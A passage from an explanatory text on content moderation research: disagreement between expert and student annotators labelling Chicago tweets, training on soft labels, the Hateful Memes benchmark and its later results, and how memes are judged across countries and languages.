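Hand gestures appeared in 572 pictures, and the groups disagreed about aggression in roughly 42% of them. The experts distinguished between "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows affiliation, and "throwing down" the sign, which insults the gang. Hand gestures made no significant difference to whether the students marked a tweet as aggressive. The students didn't disagree with each other about gestures either, so their labels contained no evidence that gestures mattered, and hiring more students would probably not have helped.

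How often annotators agree is a common check on label quality, but it could have been misleading here. The students disagreed about aggression on only 5.7% of tweets, compared with 13.4% for the experts, mainly because both students rarely used the label. The correlation between the students' labels was 0.23, compared with 0.54 for the experts.

A researcher interviewed the experts about 60 tweets, roughly a tenth of those in dispute. One expert had labelled a picture of a handmade card "loss" because she recognised it as the kind people send from prison. Both experts knew that a drawing of several faces showed local rappers who had died violently. They also admitted that they had sometimes clicked the wrong label, perhaps because they worked so fast, so some of the disagreements are mistakes and not evidence about the community.

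Patton and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap in aggression labels. The experts may have preferred to mark too much because someone they know could die if a threat is missed, whereas a student would be little affected. The students may have avoided labels that fit stereotypes of communities of colour.

The second motive is hard to reconcile with how the joints were labeled, since drug use is a stereotype too. The students were also more likely than the experts to mark substance use when the picture showed a handgun. A simpler explanation for the joint labels is that the project's definition of substance use included pictures that show a drug, so the students were often right by that definition. The experts had never received it and may have thought a joint too ordinary to mention.

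The study had only two people in each group, so it can't show how Chicago residents or social work students in general would label these tweets. Expert 2 labeled 50% more tweets as aggressive than Expert 1 did, and a third expert might have differed from both. The paper's confidence intervals account for the choice of tweets but not the choice of annotators.

### How many of the tweets were aggressive?

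The answer depends on the rule the researchers use to combine the labels. The table repeats the two earlier totals, 457 and 185, and adds approximate counts for four other rules, calculated from the percentages published by Patton and colleagues.

| A tweet is aggressive if... | Tweets | Share of all tweets |
|---|---|---|
| both students say so | about 19 | 1% |
| at least one student says so | about 124 | 7% |
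| a majority of all annotators says so | 185 | 10% |
| both experts say so | about 187 | 10% |
| at least one expert says so | about 436 | 24% |
| any annotator says so | 457 | 25% |

(The 185 probably include ties. A strict majority would nearly always need at least one student, and the students marked only 124 tweets between them.)

About 330 of the 457 tweets count as aggressive only because an expert marked them. Two people's judgments therefore largely determined what the classifier treats as aggressive. That labeling rule may suit outreach workers, but a platform that used it to delete posts would be harsh on the people who wrote them.

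The choice of labels also affects how good a classifier looks, as in the earlier example of relabelled posts. A classifier that flagged exactly the 436 tweets that either expert marked would make no errors by the experts' labels. By the students' labels, only about 104 of its flags would be right, a precision of 24%, and it would wrongly flag 19% of the harmless tweets.

### Contextual analysis, step by step

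The students followed the Contextual Analysis of Social Media procedure, which *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail. In the invented post from earlier, for example, a young man holds something shaped like a gun above the caption "pull up".

1. The annotator writes down what the post seems to mean without any context. Here that might be "a dare to rivals". This brings out her assumptions.
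2. She examines the words, emoji and hashtags and looks up any she doesn't know. She learns that "pull up" can also be a friendly invitation.
3. She looks at the author, his contacts, events the post may refer to, how far it has spread and how people have replied. Friends joking about a plastic gun would make a threat less likely, and a recent shooting might make it more likely.
4. She compares her new reading with the first one and records the evidence for it.
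5. She chooses a label. A second student does the same, and a domain expert or an experienced member of the lab settles any disagreement.

The domain experts in this part of the project were a different pair, two young men who had left gangs. They provided much of the knowledge needed for the second and third steps. They explained that the clapping hands emoji can refer to shooting someone, which makes some cheerful-looking tweets sinister. They also recognised an apparent reference to a killing as a line from a song by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. Without them, the students would have labelled that tweet as aggressive.

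At first the two men didn't think of their knowledge as expertise, and they left out things that seemed obvious to them. The team had them label tweets together with people who didn't know the area, so that they would notice what needed explaining. Their explanations also helped the team build a program that identifies nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in these tweets. The program was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 81.5% for an existing tool made for Twitter. But the two men sometimes contradicted each other, and Frey and colleagues came to doubt that every post has one right reading.

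The procedure is slow. Each student interpreted 100 tweets a week, so one student would need more than four months for 1,851 tweets. To save the experts' time, Patton and colleagues trained a simple program to predict which tweets the students and experts would label differently, using the nine kinds of object that annotators had marked in the pictures. After training on only 50 tweets, it reached an F1 of about 0.55, compared with roughly 0.25 for a baseline that used only the overall rate of disagreement. A platform could use such a program to send likely disputes to people who know the community, but a person or another program would first have to identify the objects.

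In *Contextual Analysis of Social Media* (2020), the research group tested whether the careful labels made a better classifier by training one on them and another on labels that software had assigned automatically. The first did better, but the researchers asked whether this was helpful or harmful for preventing gun violence. It could be either, because a classifier that recognises song lyrics might avoid wrongly flagging a teenager, but one that recognises local slang also makes the teenager easier to watch.

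### Training on disagreement

Each rule in the table above turns several opinions into a yes or a no. Researchers have also tried to keep the disagreement and train on it. The simplest way is a soft label, the share of annotators who chose the category. If one of four people calls a tweet aggressive, its soft label is q = 0.25. In training, the classifier produces a score s between 0 and 1 and receives the penalty

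penalty = −q × ln(s) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − s).

The penalty is smallest when s equals q, so the classifier learns to give disputed tweets intermediate scores. But a soft label does not record who disagreed. A tweet gets 0.5 whether both experts and neither student marked it or one person from each group did. The first case may involve a hand sign that only residents understand, while the second may just be a borderline insult.

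The alternative is to predict how each annotator would label a text. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with a separate task for each approach, using texts that people had labelled for irony, sarcasm and similar qualities. In principle, a platform could use the second approach to predict how a Chicago resident would read a tweet.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested both approaches on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. A model trained on majority votes was right on about 80% of the posts where annotators agreed and 58% of those where they disagreed. Soft labels made no real difference. A model with a separate output for each of 106 annotators did worse on the disputed posts, at 55%.

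These results look worse than they are, partly because accuracy requires one correct answer per post and so doesn't measure whether a model can predict that a third of annotators would object. The researchers also averaged the 106 outputs into a single answer, which they acknowledge can obscure minority views again. The model with separate outputs had the one advantage of being less confident when it was wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive. Its average confidence in those errors was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the model trained on majority votes. A platform could send such uncertain cases to a human reviewer.

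HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words behind their decisions. When one annotator labeled a post hateful and another labeled it offensive, the two had highlighted largely the same words in 58% of cases. They apparently noticed the same things but disagreed about what counts as hateful. In Chicago, the experts often knew something the students did not. A soft label records both kinds of disagreement in the same way.

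Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms for predicting individual annotators' labels, using 46 collections of English texts. The algorithms made larger errors for annotators who tended to disagree with the others, and how many texts a person had labelled made no significant difference. If a platform added a few residents to a large pool of ordinary moderators, its model would probably be worst at predicting the residents, and extra labels from them might not fix that.

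These experiments used only text. *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (2026) applied soft labels to sexist memes, but its model also used only the words in them.

### Would labels from the community be enough?

A platform could also train on community members' labels alone. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected labels for 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women, from both members of each group and outsiders. Much of the text was machine-generated. In posts about women, Jewish people, LGBTQ+ people and Black people, outsiders more often saw harm where group members saw none. In posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that group members saw. Outsiders erred in both directions in Chicago too, but the comparison is loose because the group members here belonged to the group a post was about, while the Chicago experts shared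 a community with the people who wrote the posts.

Suvarna and colleagues then trained the same language model on different sets of labels and tested it against the group members' judgements. It matched those judgements 72.3% of the time after training on outsiders' labels, 74.9% with everyone's labels combined, and 75.2% with group members' labels alone. The test had 669 posts, so the last two results differ by about two posts. Adding group members' labels therefore improved accuracy more than removing outsiders' labels did.

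Members of a community may also disagree among themselves. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators about posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Only 21 people took part, all recruited through networks for AI researchers, but even with such similar careers, members of the same community did not share a single view that a classifier could learn.

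People's labels are also affected by what they have just been thinking about. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. Some first had a short conversation with a chatbot about their own experience of the topic. Their average harm rating was 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the others, and they agreed with one another less. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that they may partly have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Choosing people with direct experience of the topic made no significant difference to the harm ratings. In Chicago, the students had two weeks of preparation and the experts had almost none, so training, rather than where they lived, may explain some of the gap between them.

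## The Hateful Memes benchmark

The Chicago classifier did hardly better using both image and text than using only the more useful of the two. Computer scientists had seen the same problem in other tasks. Programs that answered questions about photographs or translated their captions could do well without making much use of the photographs. In May 2020 Facebook released Hateful Memes, a collection of 10,000 memes (pictures with a short text written across them) on which programs should need both picture and text to do well. It has since become a common benchmark, a shared test that research groups use to compare their systems.

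### One hateful meme and its harmless twins

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* defines hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people because of a characteristic such as race, religion, nationality, sex or disability. Attacks include comparing people to animals, calling for their exclusion and joking about hate crimes. The definition excludes insults to terrorist groups, and insults to celebrities that are unrelated to these characteristics.

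For example, a meme about an invented country, Norland, might show a photo of a snail with the text "Norlanders on their way to work". It compares people of one nationality to an animal, so it is hateful by this definition, if only mildly. An annotator looks for the smallest change that makes the meme harmless, which could be replacing the photo with one of a crowded train or changing the text to "A snail crosses the garden path".

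A text-only classifier gets identical input for the train meme and one of the snail memes, so it must misclassify one of them. An image-only classifier must likewise misclassify one of the two snail memes, because they share a picture. Only a classifier that uses both text and image can label all three memes correctly.

The swaps make it harder, but not impossible, to classify memes from the image or text alone. Of every 100 test memes, 40 are hateful only when the image and text are combined, and 10 are hateful in one input alone, nearly always the text. Another 20 are harmless because an annotator swapped the image, 20 because an annotator swapped the text, and 10 are unrelated harmless memes. If each image-swapped meme has its own hateful counterpart with the same text in the test set, a text-only classifier makes at least 20 errors per 100 memes, so its accuracy could in principle still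 reach 80%.

Facebook's researchers started with more than a million images posted in public social media groups in the United States. They removed duplicates and pictures that were not memes, which left 162,000. Annotators then discarded memes that were not in English or that broke other rules, such as those on nudity or calls to violence. The researchers also dropped memes with slurs, since a slur is hateful whatever the picture. For each of the remaining memes, about 46,000, annotators looked for a Getty Images stock photo that preserved the meaning, and rebuilt the meme on it. This avoided copyright problems and gave researchers the exact text without needing software to read it from the picture. The process took an average of 27 minutes per finished meme.

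### The scores of 2020

The table gives the original test results. AUROC is the chance that a system ranks a randomly chosen hateful meme above a randomly chosen harmless one.

| System | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained annotators | 84.7% | |
| Image only | 52.7% | 0.54 |
| Text only | 62.8% | 0.69 |
| Late fusion (average of two scores) | 63.2% | 0.69 |
| Image and text features joined | 61.5% | 0.68 |
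| Best network that mixes words and image regions internally | 69.5% | 0.75 |

Half the test memes are hateful, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The image-only classifier scored barely above that, and the two simple methods of combining image and text were not clearly more accurate than the text-only classifier. The benchmark's design worked as the researchers intended, and even the best baseline was 15 percentage points less accurate than people.

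Facebook then ran a competition with $100,000 in prizes (Facebook AI, *Hateful Memes Challenge winners*, 2020). Over 3,000 people entered, according to *Hateful Memes*, a page by DrivenData, which hosted the competition. The winning entry reached an AUROC of 0.84. The top five all reached at least 0.79, with accuracies of 70–75%.

DrivenData compares those accuracies with "under 65%" for the best baseline. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), by the third-placed team, gives 64.73%. The revised paper has 69.5%, which makes the competition's gain look much smaller, but the two sets of scores are not really comparable because the final round used a new test set of 2,000 memes. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* explains that some of the harmless memes in that set were included because VisualBERT, one of the baseline networks,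 had misclassified them.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best trained system now comes close to the human figure. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 83.5% accuracy for their method, ProKDA. They built it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba that is small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters. Their comparison also includes MemeReason, another trained system, and ALARM, which has a model draw lessons from unlabelled memes.

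Two other trained systems come from overlapping teams. *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) retrieved similar memes, while *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to reason in writing before it answers. *PEST* (2026) instead gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a few examples and no further training.

| System | Underlying model | Trained on the benchmark? | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
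|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 63.4 | 60.2 |
| Zero-shot | GPT-4o | No | 65.0 | |
| ALARM | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | No | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| *PEST* | GPT-4o | No, a few examples | | 80.3 |
| Labels only | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 75.6 | 75.2 |
| MemeReason | Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 81.2 | 79.0 |
| *ExPO-HM* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | | 81.1 |
| Retrieval | Qwen2-VL-7B | Yes | 82.1 | |
| ProKDA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 83.5 | 83.4 |

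The main test set has only 1,000 memes, so a score in this range has a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way. Luck could easily explain the order of the last few systems and the gap between ProKDA and people. Xu and colleagues report 80.8% for the retrieval method on the newer Qwen2.5-VL, lower than its original result on the older model.

The two GPT-4o results are hard to reconcile. The zero-shot figure comes from Mei, Chen and colleagues, who also gave open models four examples each and found almost no benefit. Qwen2-VL-7B, for instance, went from 63.2% to 63.8%. If examples help other models so little, the choice of prompt may explain part of GPT-4o's jump to 80.3 in *PEST*.

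These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results give little evidence of what the strongest general models of late 2026 can do. This gap exists partly because providers can block requests that contain harmful memes. When Mei, Sun and colleagues tried OpenAI's reasoning models, the company's servers blocked over 30% of the requests for this reason. Xu and colleagues left out closed models for a similar reason.

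*Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) compared newer general models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with trained classifiers, but on HarMeme, a set of COVID-19 memes. The trained classifiers still did better and cost much less to run. Their advantage nearly disappeared, though, on a set of hate memes chosen because a small detail decides the label. The best trained classifier reached 71.4%, while Google's open Gemma 3 model reached 70.4% with no task-specific training.

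### What produced the gain

Most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of labelled examples. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on only the memes and their labels raised its accuracy from 63.4% to 75.6%. The other methods add another five to eight percentage points.

For retrieval, Mei, Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way, then trained a small additional network to rearrange the lists of numbers that represent the memes. For each meme, the software finds a similar one with the same label and a similar one with the opposite label. If their similarities to the meme are a and b, the penalty is

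penalty = −ln(e^a / (e^a + e^b)).

Suppose the hateful snail meme has a similarity of 0.8 to its harmless twin with the train, because the words are identical, and 0.6 to another hateful meme. The penalty is then 0.80, and it falls to 0.60 if training reverses the two similarities. The network therefore learns to separate the twins that Facebook's annotators made. Accuracy on the benchmark rose from 78.6% to 82.1%. Training takes under four hours on one graphics processor.

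The system can then classify a new meme by a vote among the most similar labelled ones, with closer memes counting for more. The vote makes no difference on the benchmark (81.8%), but it matters a lot for other kinds of meme. *MIND* (2025) retrieves similar memes without labels, only to give an untrained model context. It reached 66.4% in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, about the same as GPT-4o alone.

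Moderators need to know why a system flagged a meme, so written reasoning would be useful to them. But in experiments by Xu and colleagues, simply training a model to explain before answering lowered its accuracy from 75.6% to 72.0%.

Mei, Sun and colleagues addressed this problem by imitating how companies train moderators. Their model first learns from a policy manual that lists kinds of attack and target groups. It is then trained to identify the attack and the target in a meme, and later to decide whether the meme is hateful. It receives a bonus for high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and loses points for high confidence in a wrong one. With ordinary reinforcement learning, macro-F1 was 74.5. The manual raised it to 75.8, the order of the exercises to 78.4 and the confidence bonus to 81.1.

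ProKDA trains a model to explain memes and to classify them in separate stages. Before training, software looks up the references in each training meme on Wikipedia and, given the correct label, writes an explanation. The model learns to produce these explanations, then to answer yes or no to whether a meme is hateful, and finally trains further on the memes it was least sure about. Leaving out the first training stage lowered the score by 3.1 points. The finished model classifies a meme without first writing an explanation, so any explanation a moderator reads is generated separately and, even if sensible, may not be the reason the model flagged the meme.

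### Memes from elsewhere

The benchmark's memes pair stock photos with clean, separately supplied text, which makes them easier to process than most memes people post. In *Memes in the Wild*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) tested benchmark-trained models on memes from Pinterest. Software had to extract the text from these images, and its errors made the multimodal models perform worse. The Pinterest memes also included many of a different kind, such as screenshots of conversations or words on a plain background.

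Real memes also appear within posts. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) gave vision-language models 2,455 memes from X, 4chan and the Chinese platform Weibo, along with the surrounding posts. The added context helped only inconsistently, and it often made the models worse at identifying which kind of hate a meme contained.

Mei, Chen and colleagues measured how well training on Hateful Memes carries over to other collections. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2-VL-7B.

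| Test memes | No training | Trained on Hateful Memes | Retrieval training on Hateful Memes, then a vote among labelled memes of the new kind | Trained on memes of the new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarMeme (COVID-19) | 64.1 | 55.2 | 81.7 | 85.9 |
| MAMI (misogyny) | 58.5 | 61.9 | 75.6 | 72.4 |
| PrideMM (LGBTQ+ topics) | 65.3 | 64.5 | 69.3 | 75.1 |

Ordinary training on the benchmark barely helped elsewhere, and it made performance worse on COVID-19 memes. This is partly because HarMeme's labels record whether a meme is harmful, which isn't the same as hateful. The vote recovers much of the loss without retraining, but it needs labelled memes of the new kind, so someone must already have noticed the new theme and judged examples of it.

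Sharma and Patil ran a test in the other direction. They trained four classifiers to detect hate in PrideMM, which consists of real memes, and tested them on the same task in Hateful Memes. Accuracy was between 55% and 61%, where guessing gives 50%. I think this suggests that the classifiers mostly learned the themes of PrideMM.

 

The benchmark's share of hateful memes also differs from the share in real life. If a system with ProKDA's 83.5% accuracy made errors equally often on hateful and harmless memes, its false positive rate would be 16.5%. If 2.7% of posts broke the rule, as in the Bluesky sample, only about 12% of the posts it flagged would break the rule. This estimate is too pessimistic for everyday posts, because most harmless posts are much easier to classify than the harmless memes that annotators built to look hateful, but it shows that 83.5% accuracy is far from usable.

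### Disputed labels and leaked answers

The human score of 84.7% measures how often a new group of trained annotators agreed with the official labels. Although they had studied the same definition, they disagreed with about one label in seven. The original annotators had four hours of training, and their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.68, where 1 is perfect. Experts checked every test label, which presumably removed careless mistakes but not real differences of opinion. Annotators from other countries might dispute more of the labels, or different ones.

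A system that scored 95% might therefore have learned the labelling habits of one annotation company rather than how to understand memes better than people do. This is already possible for a system that scores 83.5%, and overall accuracy cannot show whether its errors fall on memes that people find doubtful or on ones they find obvious.

The memes have also been available to researchers since 2020, so a newer model's training data may include some of the test memes, perhaps with their labels. The low zero-shot scores suggest that the models in the table had not memorised many answers, since GPT-4o would probably have scored above 65% if it had. This reasoning doesn't apply to *PEST*, because a few examples might help a model recall the dataset from its training as well as understand the task.

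Simpler leaks do occur in this field. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) points out that Harm-P, a set of memes about US politics, has many duplicates across its training and test sets. The retrieval system of Mei, Chen and colleagues scored 91.6% on Harm-P, its best result across six collections. If they used the original version, the duplicates may have raised that score.

### When a group's name becomes a warning sign

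Facebook's researchers introduced the swaps partly to stop classifiers from treating words such as "black" or "white" as evidence of hate. The swaps achieve this only in part. Two of the three snail memes mention Norlanders, and one of those two is hateful. The third doesn't mention them and is harmless, so a classifier can still reduce its errors by giving a higher score to any text that contains "Norlanders".

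The word counts in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* fit this pattern. "Black" and "white" are among the ten most frequent words in both kinds of hateful meme, and "muslims" is among the ten in memes that are hateful through their image or text alone. "Black", "white" and "islam" are also frequent in memes where annotators swapped the image, as expected, since the text stayed the same. But no racial or religious term is among the ten most frequent words in memes where annotators swapped the text or in the unrelated harmless memes.

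*Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) gives a likely reason. Most of the text swaps describe the picture, as "A snail crosses the garden path" does. A classifier can therefore learn a second shortcut, treating plain descriptions as harmless without interpreting the original joke.

The same logic applies to pictures. A photo that shows members of a group stays when the annotator changes the text and disappears when the annotator changes the image, so memes with such a photo are hateful more often than memes without one. The researchers counted objects in the pictures and found a fairly even balance, but their software used labels such as "person", "tie" and "dog", which would not show whether, say, headscarves are more common in the hateful memes.

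Testing a classifier on the picture alone is no longer very informative either. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* found that an image-only version of CLIP, a widely used model that links pictures and words, clearly beat the text-only version. This is probably because CLIP can read the words printed on the picture, so the "image-only" classifier also had access to the text.

The word counts show that a shortcut was available, but not whether a particular system used it. Researchers could test this by changing only the group in an otherwise identical meme and comparing the scores, much as they do with dialect and skin colour in other posts. The false positive rate for harmless memes about each group would also help. Mei, Sun and colleagues report an F1 of 77.2 for naming the group that a meme attacks, which is a different measure.

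Overall accuracy can hide a large problem of this kind. Suppose 40 of the 500 harmless test memes mention one religion, and a system wrongly flags 20 of them. The false positive rate for memes about that religion is then 50%, but these errors lower the system's overall accuracy by only two points.

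## Memes judged across countries and languages

A classifier's accuracy on Hateful Memes can't show whether people in another country would agree with its decisions. To study this, one research group asked people in different countries to judge the same memes, and another tested models on collections of memes in six languages.

### The same memes in five countries

For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) created German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin versions of 300 English-language memes by translating the captions. Annotators from five countries, including the United States and India, judged whether each meme was hateful.

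On average, pairs of countries gave the same label to 74% of the memes. Randomly formed groups of annotators agreed significantly more often, so differences between individuals don't fully explain the disagreement between countries. Agreement was lowest between the United States and India, at 67%. Bui and colleagues examined the memes and attributed this to cultural differences.

These percentages make agreement look stronger than it is, because some of it could occur by chance. If two countries each labelled a random half of the memes hateful, they would still agree on 50%. On that assumption, 74% is about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and 67% is about a third of the way.

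The American and Indian labels agree on 67% of the 300 memes and differ on about 99. A classifier that gives each meme a single answer must be wrong about all 99 by one country's labels or the other's. If it matched the American labels perfectly, it would be only 67% accurate by the Indian ones. A better model cannot remove these errors unless it gives different answers for different countries.

The researchers then tested five large vision-language models zero-shot. The models agreed more closely with the American labels than with those from the other countries, even when both the meme and the prompt were in those countries' main languages.

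The models may have learned American views about what counts as hateful. Another possible explanation is that the memes came from English-language internet culture, so American annotators and models trained largely on English text may have recognised more of the references. Agreement also depends on how often each country uses the label. Suppose one country calls 40% of the memes hateful and another 60%. A program that labels every meme as not hateful, regardless of content, would agree with the first country on 60% of the memes and with the second on 40%.

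### Collections in six languages

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, wanted memes that people had made within their own culture, so they used existing collections in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. The Arabic memes deal with regional political propaganda and religious symbols, while the Spanish ones come from Mexico and include sexist and class-based abuse. The English memes come from the Hateful Memes dataset.

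The team gave seven general models each meme with its caption and asked them to choose a label. It varied the language of the prompt and the caption, and provided either no examples or one per label. It also tested two specialised systems, Pro-Cap and PromptHate, after fine-tuning them separately on each language.

The table gives the zero-shot macro-F1 of four general models on the original captions. The first score is for an English prompt and the second for a prompt in the language of the meme. The "never flagging" column, calculated from the shares of each label, is the score of a program that classifies every meme as harmless.

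| Memes | Labelled hateful | Never flagging | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 13% | 0.465 | 0.756 / 0.765 | 0.655 / 0.316 | 0.651 / 0.557 | 0.539 / 0.481 |
| Bengali | 37% | 0.385 | 0.610 / 0.607 | 0.654 / 0.604 | 0.541 / 0.578 | 0.518 / 0.435 |
| English | 36% | 0.390 | 0.650 | 0.646 | 0.574 | 0.650 |
| German | 58% | 0.295 | 0.635 / 0.708 | 0.513 / 0.490 | 0.367 / 0.521 | 0.316 / 0.435 |
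| Italian | 50% | 0.333 | 0.676 / 0.592 | 0.700 / 0.737 | 0.733 / 0.628 | 0.618 / 0.604 |
| Spanish | 17% | 0.255 | 0.651 / 0.706 | 0.560 / 0.524 | 0.475 / 0.434 | 0.492 / 0.344 |

Low scores within a column don't show that a model is biased against those languages. A classifier that never flags anything scores 0.465 on the Arabic memes and 0.255 on the Spanish ones, partly because the Spanish collection has a third label, "inappropriate". Each collection also defines hate differently. With English prompts, Gemini scored 0.106 higher on Arabic than on English, and both GPT-4o mini and Llama did best on Italian. The English score may be low because annotators built many of the harmless memes in Hateful Memes to look hateful.

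The German results are of very little use. Wang and colleagues seem to have tested the models on only 19 memes from a collection of 179. They cite *Multi3Hate* as the source of that collection, though they criticise it for using memes that originated in English. Nearly all the German error rates for these four models are multiples of one eighth for harmless memes and one eleventh for hateful ones, and a test with 8 harmless and 11 hateful memes reproduces 14 of their 16 published German F1 scores. One exception is GPT-4o mini with a German prompt and no examples, whose error rates give about 0.39 instead of 0.490. If the test was that small, Gemini's rise from 0.635 to 0.708 with a German prompt comes from a single harmless meme that it no longer flagged. The Italian scores fit a test of 100 memes.

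The specialised systems performed better or worse depending on their training data. PromptHate did well on Italian memes after training on Spanish ones, but much worse when the training and test languages were unrelated. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how close the languages are, although the collections also differ in their subjects and labels. They recommend that platforms combine small models trained on local memes with a large general one.

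### Wrong flags and missed hate

Macro-F1 doesn't show whether a model censors too much or too little, so Wang and colleagues also published error rates. The first figure in each pair in this table is the false positive rate, and the second is the share of hateful memes the model missed. All results are zero-shot.

| Memes | Gemini 2.5 Flash, English prompt | GPT-4o mini, English prompt | GPT-4o mini, native prompt |
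|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4% / 50% | 22% / 14% | 57% / 7% |
| Bengali | 6% / 70% | 18% / 50% | 17% / 60% |
| English | 22% / 52% | 45% / 30% | 29% / 36% |
| German | 63% / 9% | 75% / 18% | 88% / 27% |
| Italian | 6% / 54% | 25% / 35% | 6% / 38% |
| Spanish | 12% / 30% | 17% / 45% | 11% / 54% |

With German left out, Gemini's main error was missing hateful memes, including 70% of those in Bengali, which would leave the people they attack with little protection. With English prompts, both models wrongly flagged harmless English memes more often than harmless Arabic, Bengali, Italian or Spanish ones. Wang and colleagues warn that models may remove too much harmless content from outside the West, but the clearest support for this in the table is that GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 57% of harmless Arabic memes when prompted in Arabic.

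They attribute that result to the model's safety training, which they describe as centred on English. In their reading of the outputs, native-language prompts made the model react to individual words, such as slang or aggressive vocabulary, even when the meme was harmless or sarcastic. This explanation may hold for Arabic, but native-language prompts lowered GPT-4o mini's false positive rate on Bengali, Italian and Spanish memes. The rate on German memes rose from 75% to 88%, a difference of one meme.

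Even the Arabic figure needs some caution. If 13% of the memes are hateful, error rates of 57% and 7% give a macro-F1 of about 0.46, whereas the published score is 0.316. The English row has a different problem. An English meme's native prompt is the English prompt, and the published F1 is accordingly the same for both, but the false positive rate is 45% in one case and 29% in the other. Either GPT-4o mini's answers varied a great deal between runs or one of the figures is a mistake. (The error rates for the other three models, InstructBLIP and two versions of CogVLM2, are inconsistent with their F1 scores and are left out here.)

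### How translation turns a complaint into hate

Problems can arise when a platform with a good English classifier translates everything into English first. Wang and colleagues give the example of an Arabic meme whose picture shows someone reacting with exaggerated innocence to a partner's complaint. It is the kind of complaint a lover makes during an argument, close in tone to "you've scared me off from dating".

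The Arabic verb is weaker in this use than the English word "hate", but machine translation uses the literal meaning and produces "You made me hate girls". The model flags the meme because the translated caption combines hatred with a group defined by gender, the pattern it was trained to detect in safety training. The translation is grammatical and nearly literal, so a check for obvious translation errors would probably miss the problem.

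Translation can also hide hate. Bengali captions lost the small markers of sarcasm that gave them their meaning and became bland statements. Arabic dialect expressions and references to regional politics became neutral phrases.

Wang and colleagues report that every model scored lower on translated captions than on the originals. Their experiment differed slightly from a platform's translation system because they translated only the separate caption and left the words printed on the picture unchanged. A model could therefore see an English caption beside Arabic writing, and some of the drop may come from that mismatch.

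The team also asked two native speakers to rate 50 translated captions for each pair of languages, from 1 to 4. Translations into English were rated 2.89 from Spanish, 3.00 from Bengali, 3.75 from Arabic and 4.00 from German. The ratings for correctness and meaning are identical for eight of the nine language pairs, although Wang and colleagues say that the translations were generally correct but preserved meaning less reliably. If the German translations were perfect, lost meaning can't explain a lower score on them. Those captions had originally been translated from English, so the team was translating them back.

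The Arabic rating shows why an average is a poor guide for moderation. Nearly every caption may have been translated well, but the few that weren't could include those that use a strong word lightly.

### Local prompts and local examples

The averages over the six languages only partly support Wang and colleagues' claim, in their abstract, that native-language prompts and one-shot learning "significantly enhance detection".

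| Model | English prompt, no examples | English prompt, one per label | Native prompt, no examples | Native prompt, one per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.663 | 0.665 | 0.671 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.621 | 0.657 | 0.553 | 0.656 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.574 | 0.652 | 0.549 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.522 | 0.520 | 0.492 | 0.557 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.314 | 0.583 | 0.386 | 0.593 |
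| CogVLM2, Chinese version | 0.482 | 0.435 | 0.287 | 0.528 |
| CogVLM2, English version | 0.481 | 0.534 | 0.302 | 0.524 |

Without examples, native-language prompts lowered the average for five of the seven models. With examples, they raised it for four and lowered it for three. This fits with *Multi3Hate*, which found that models' answers still matched the American labels more closely when another country's language was used.

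In a later study, *AHA-Memes*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models classify 1,000 Arabic memes and explain their reasoning in either English or Arabic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro-F1 was 0.709 with English reasoning and 0.726 with Arabic, and GPT-5's was 0.642 and 0.647. A smaller Gemini model did slightly worse when reasoning in Arabic. Any benefit from Arabic reasoning was small compared with the differences between the models.

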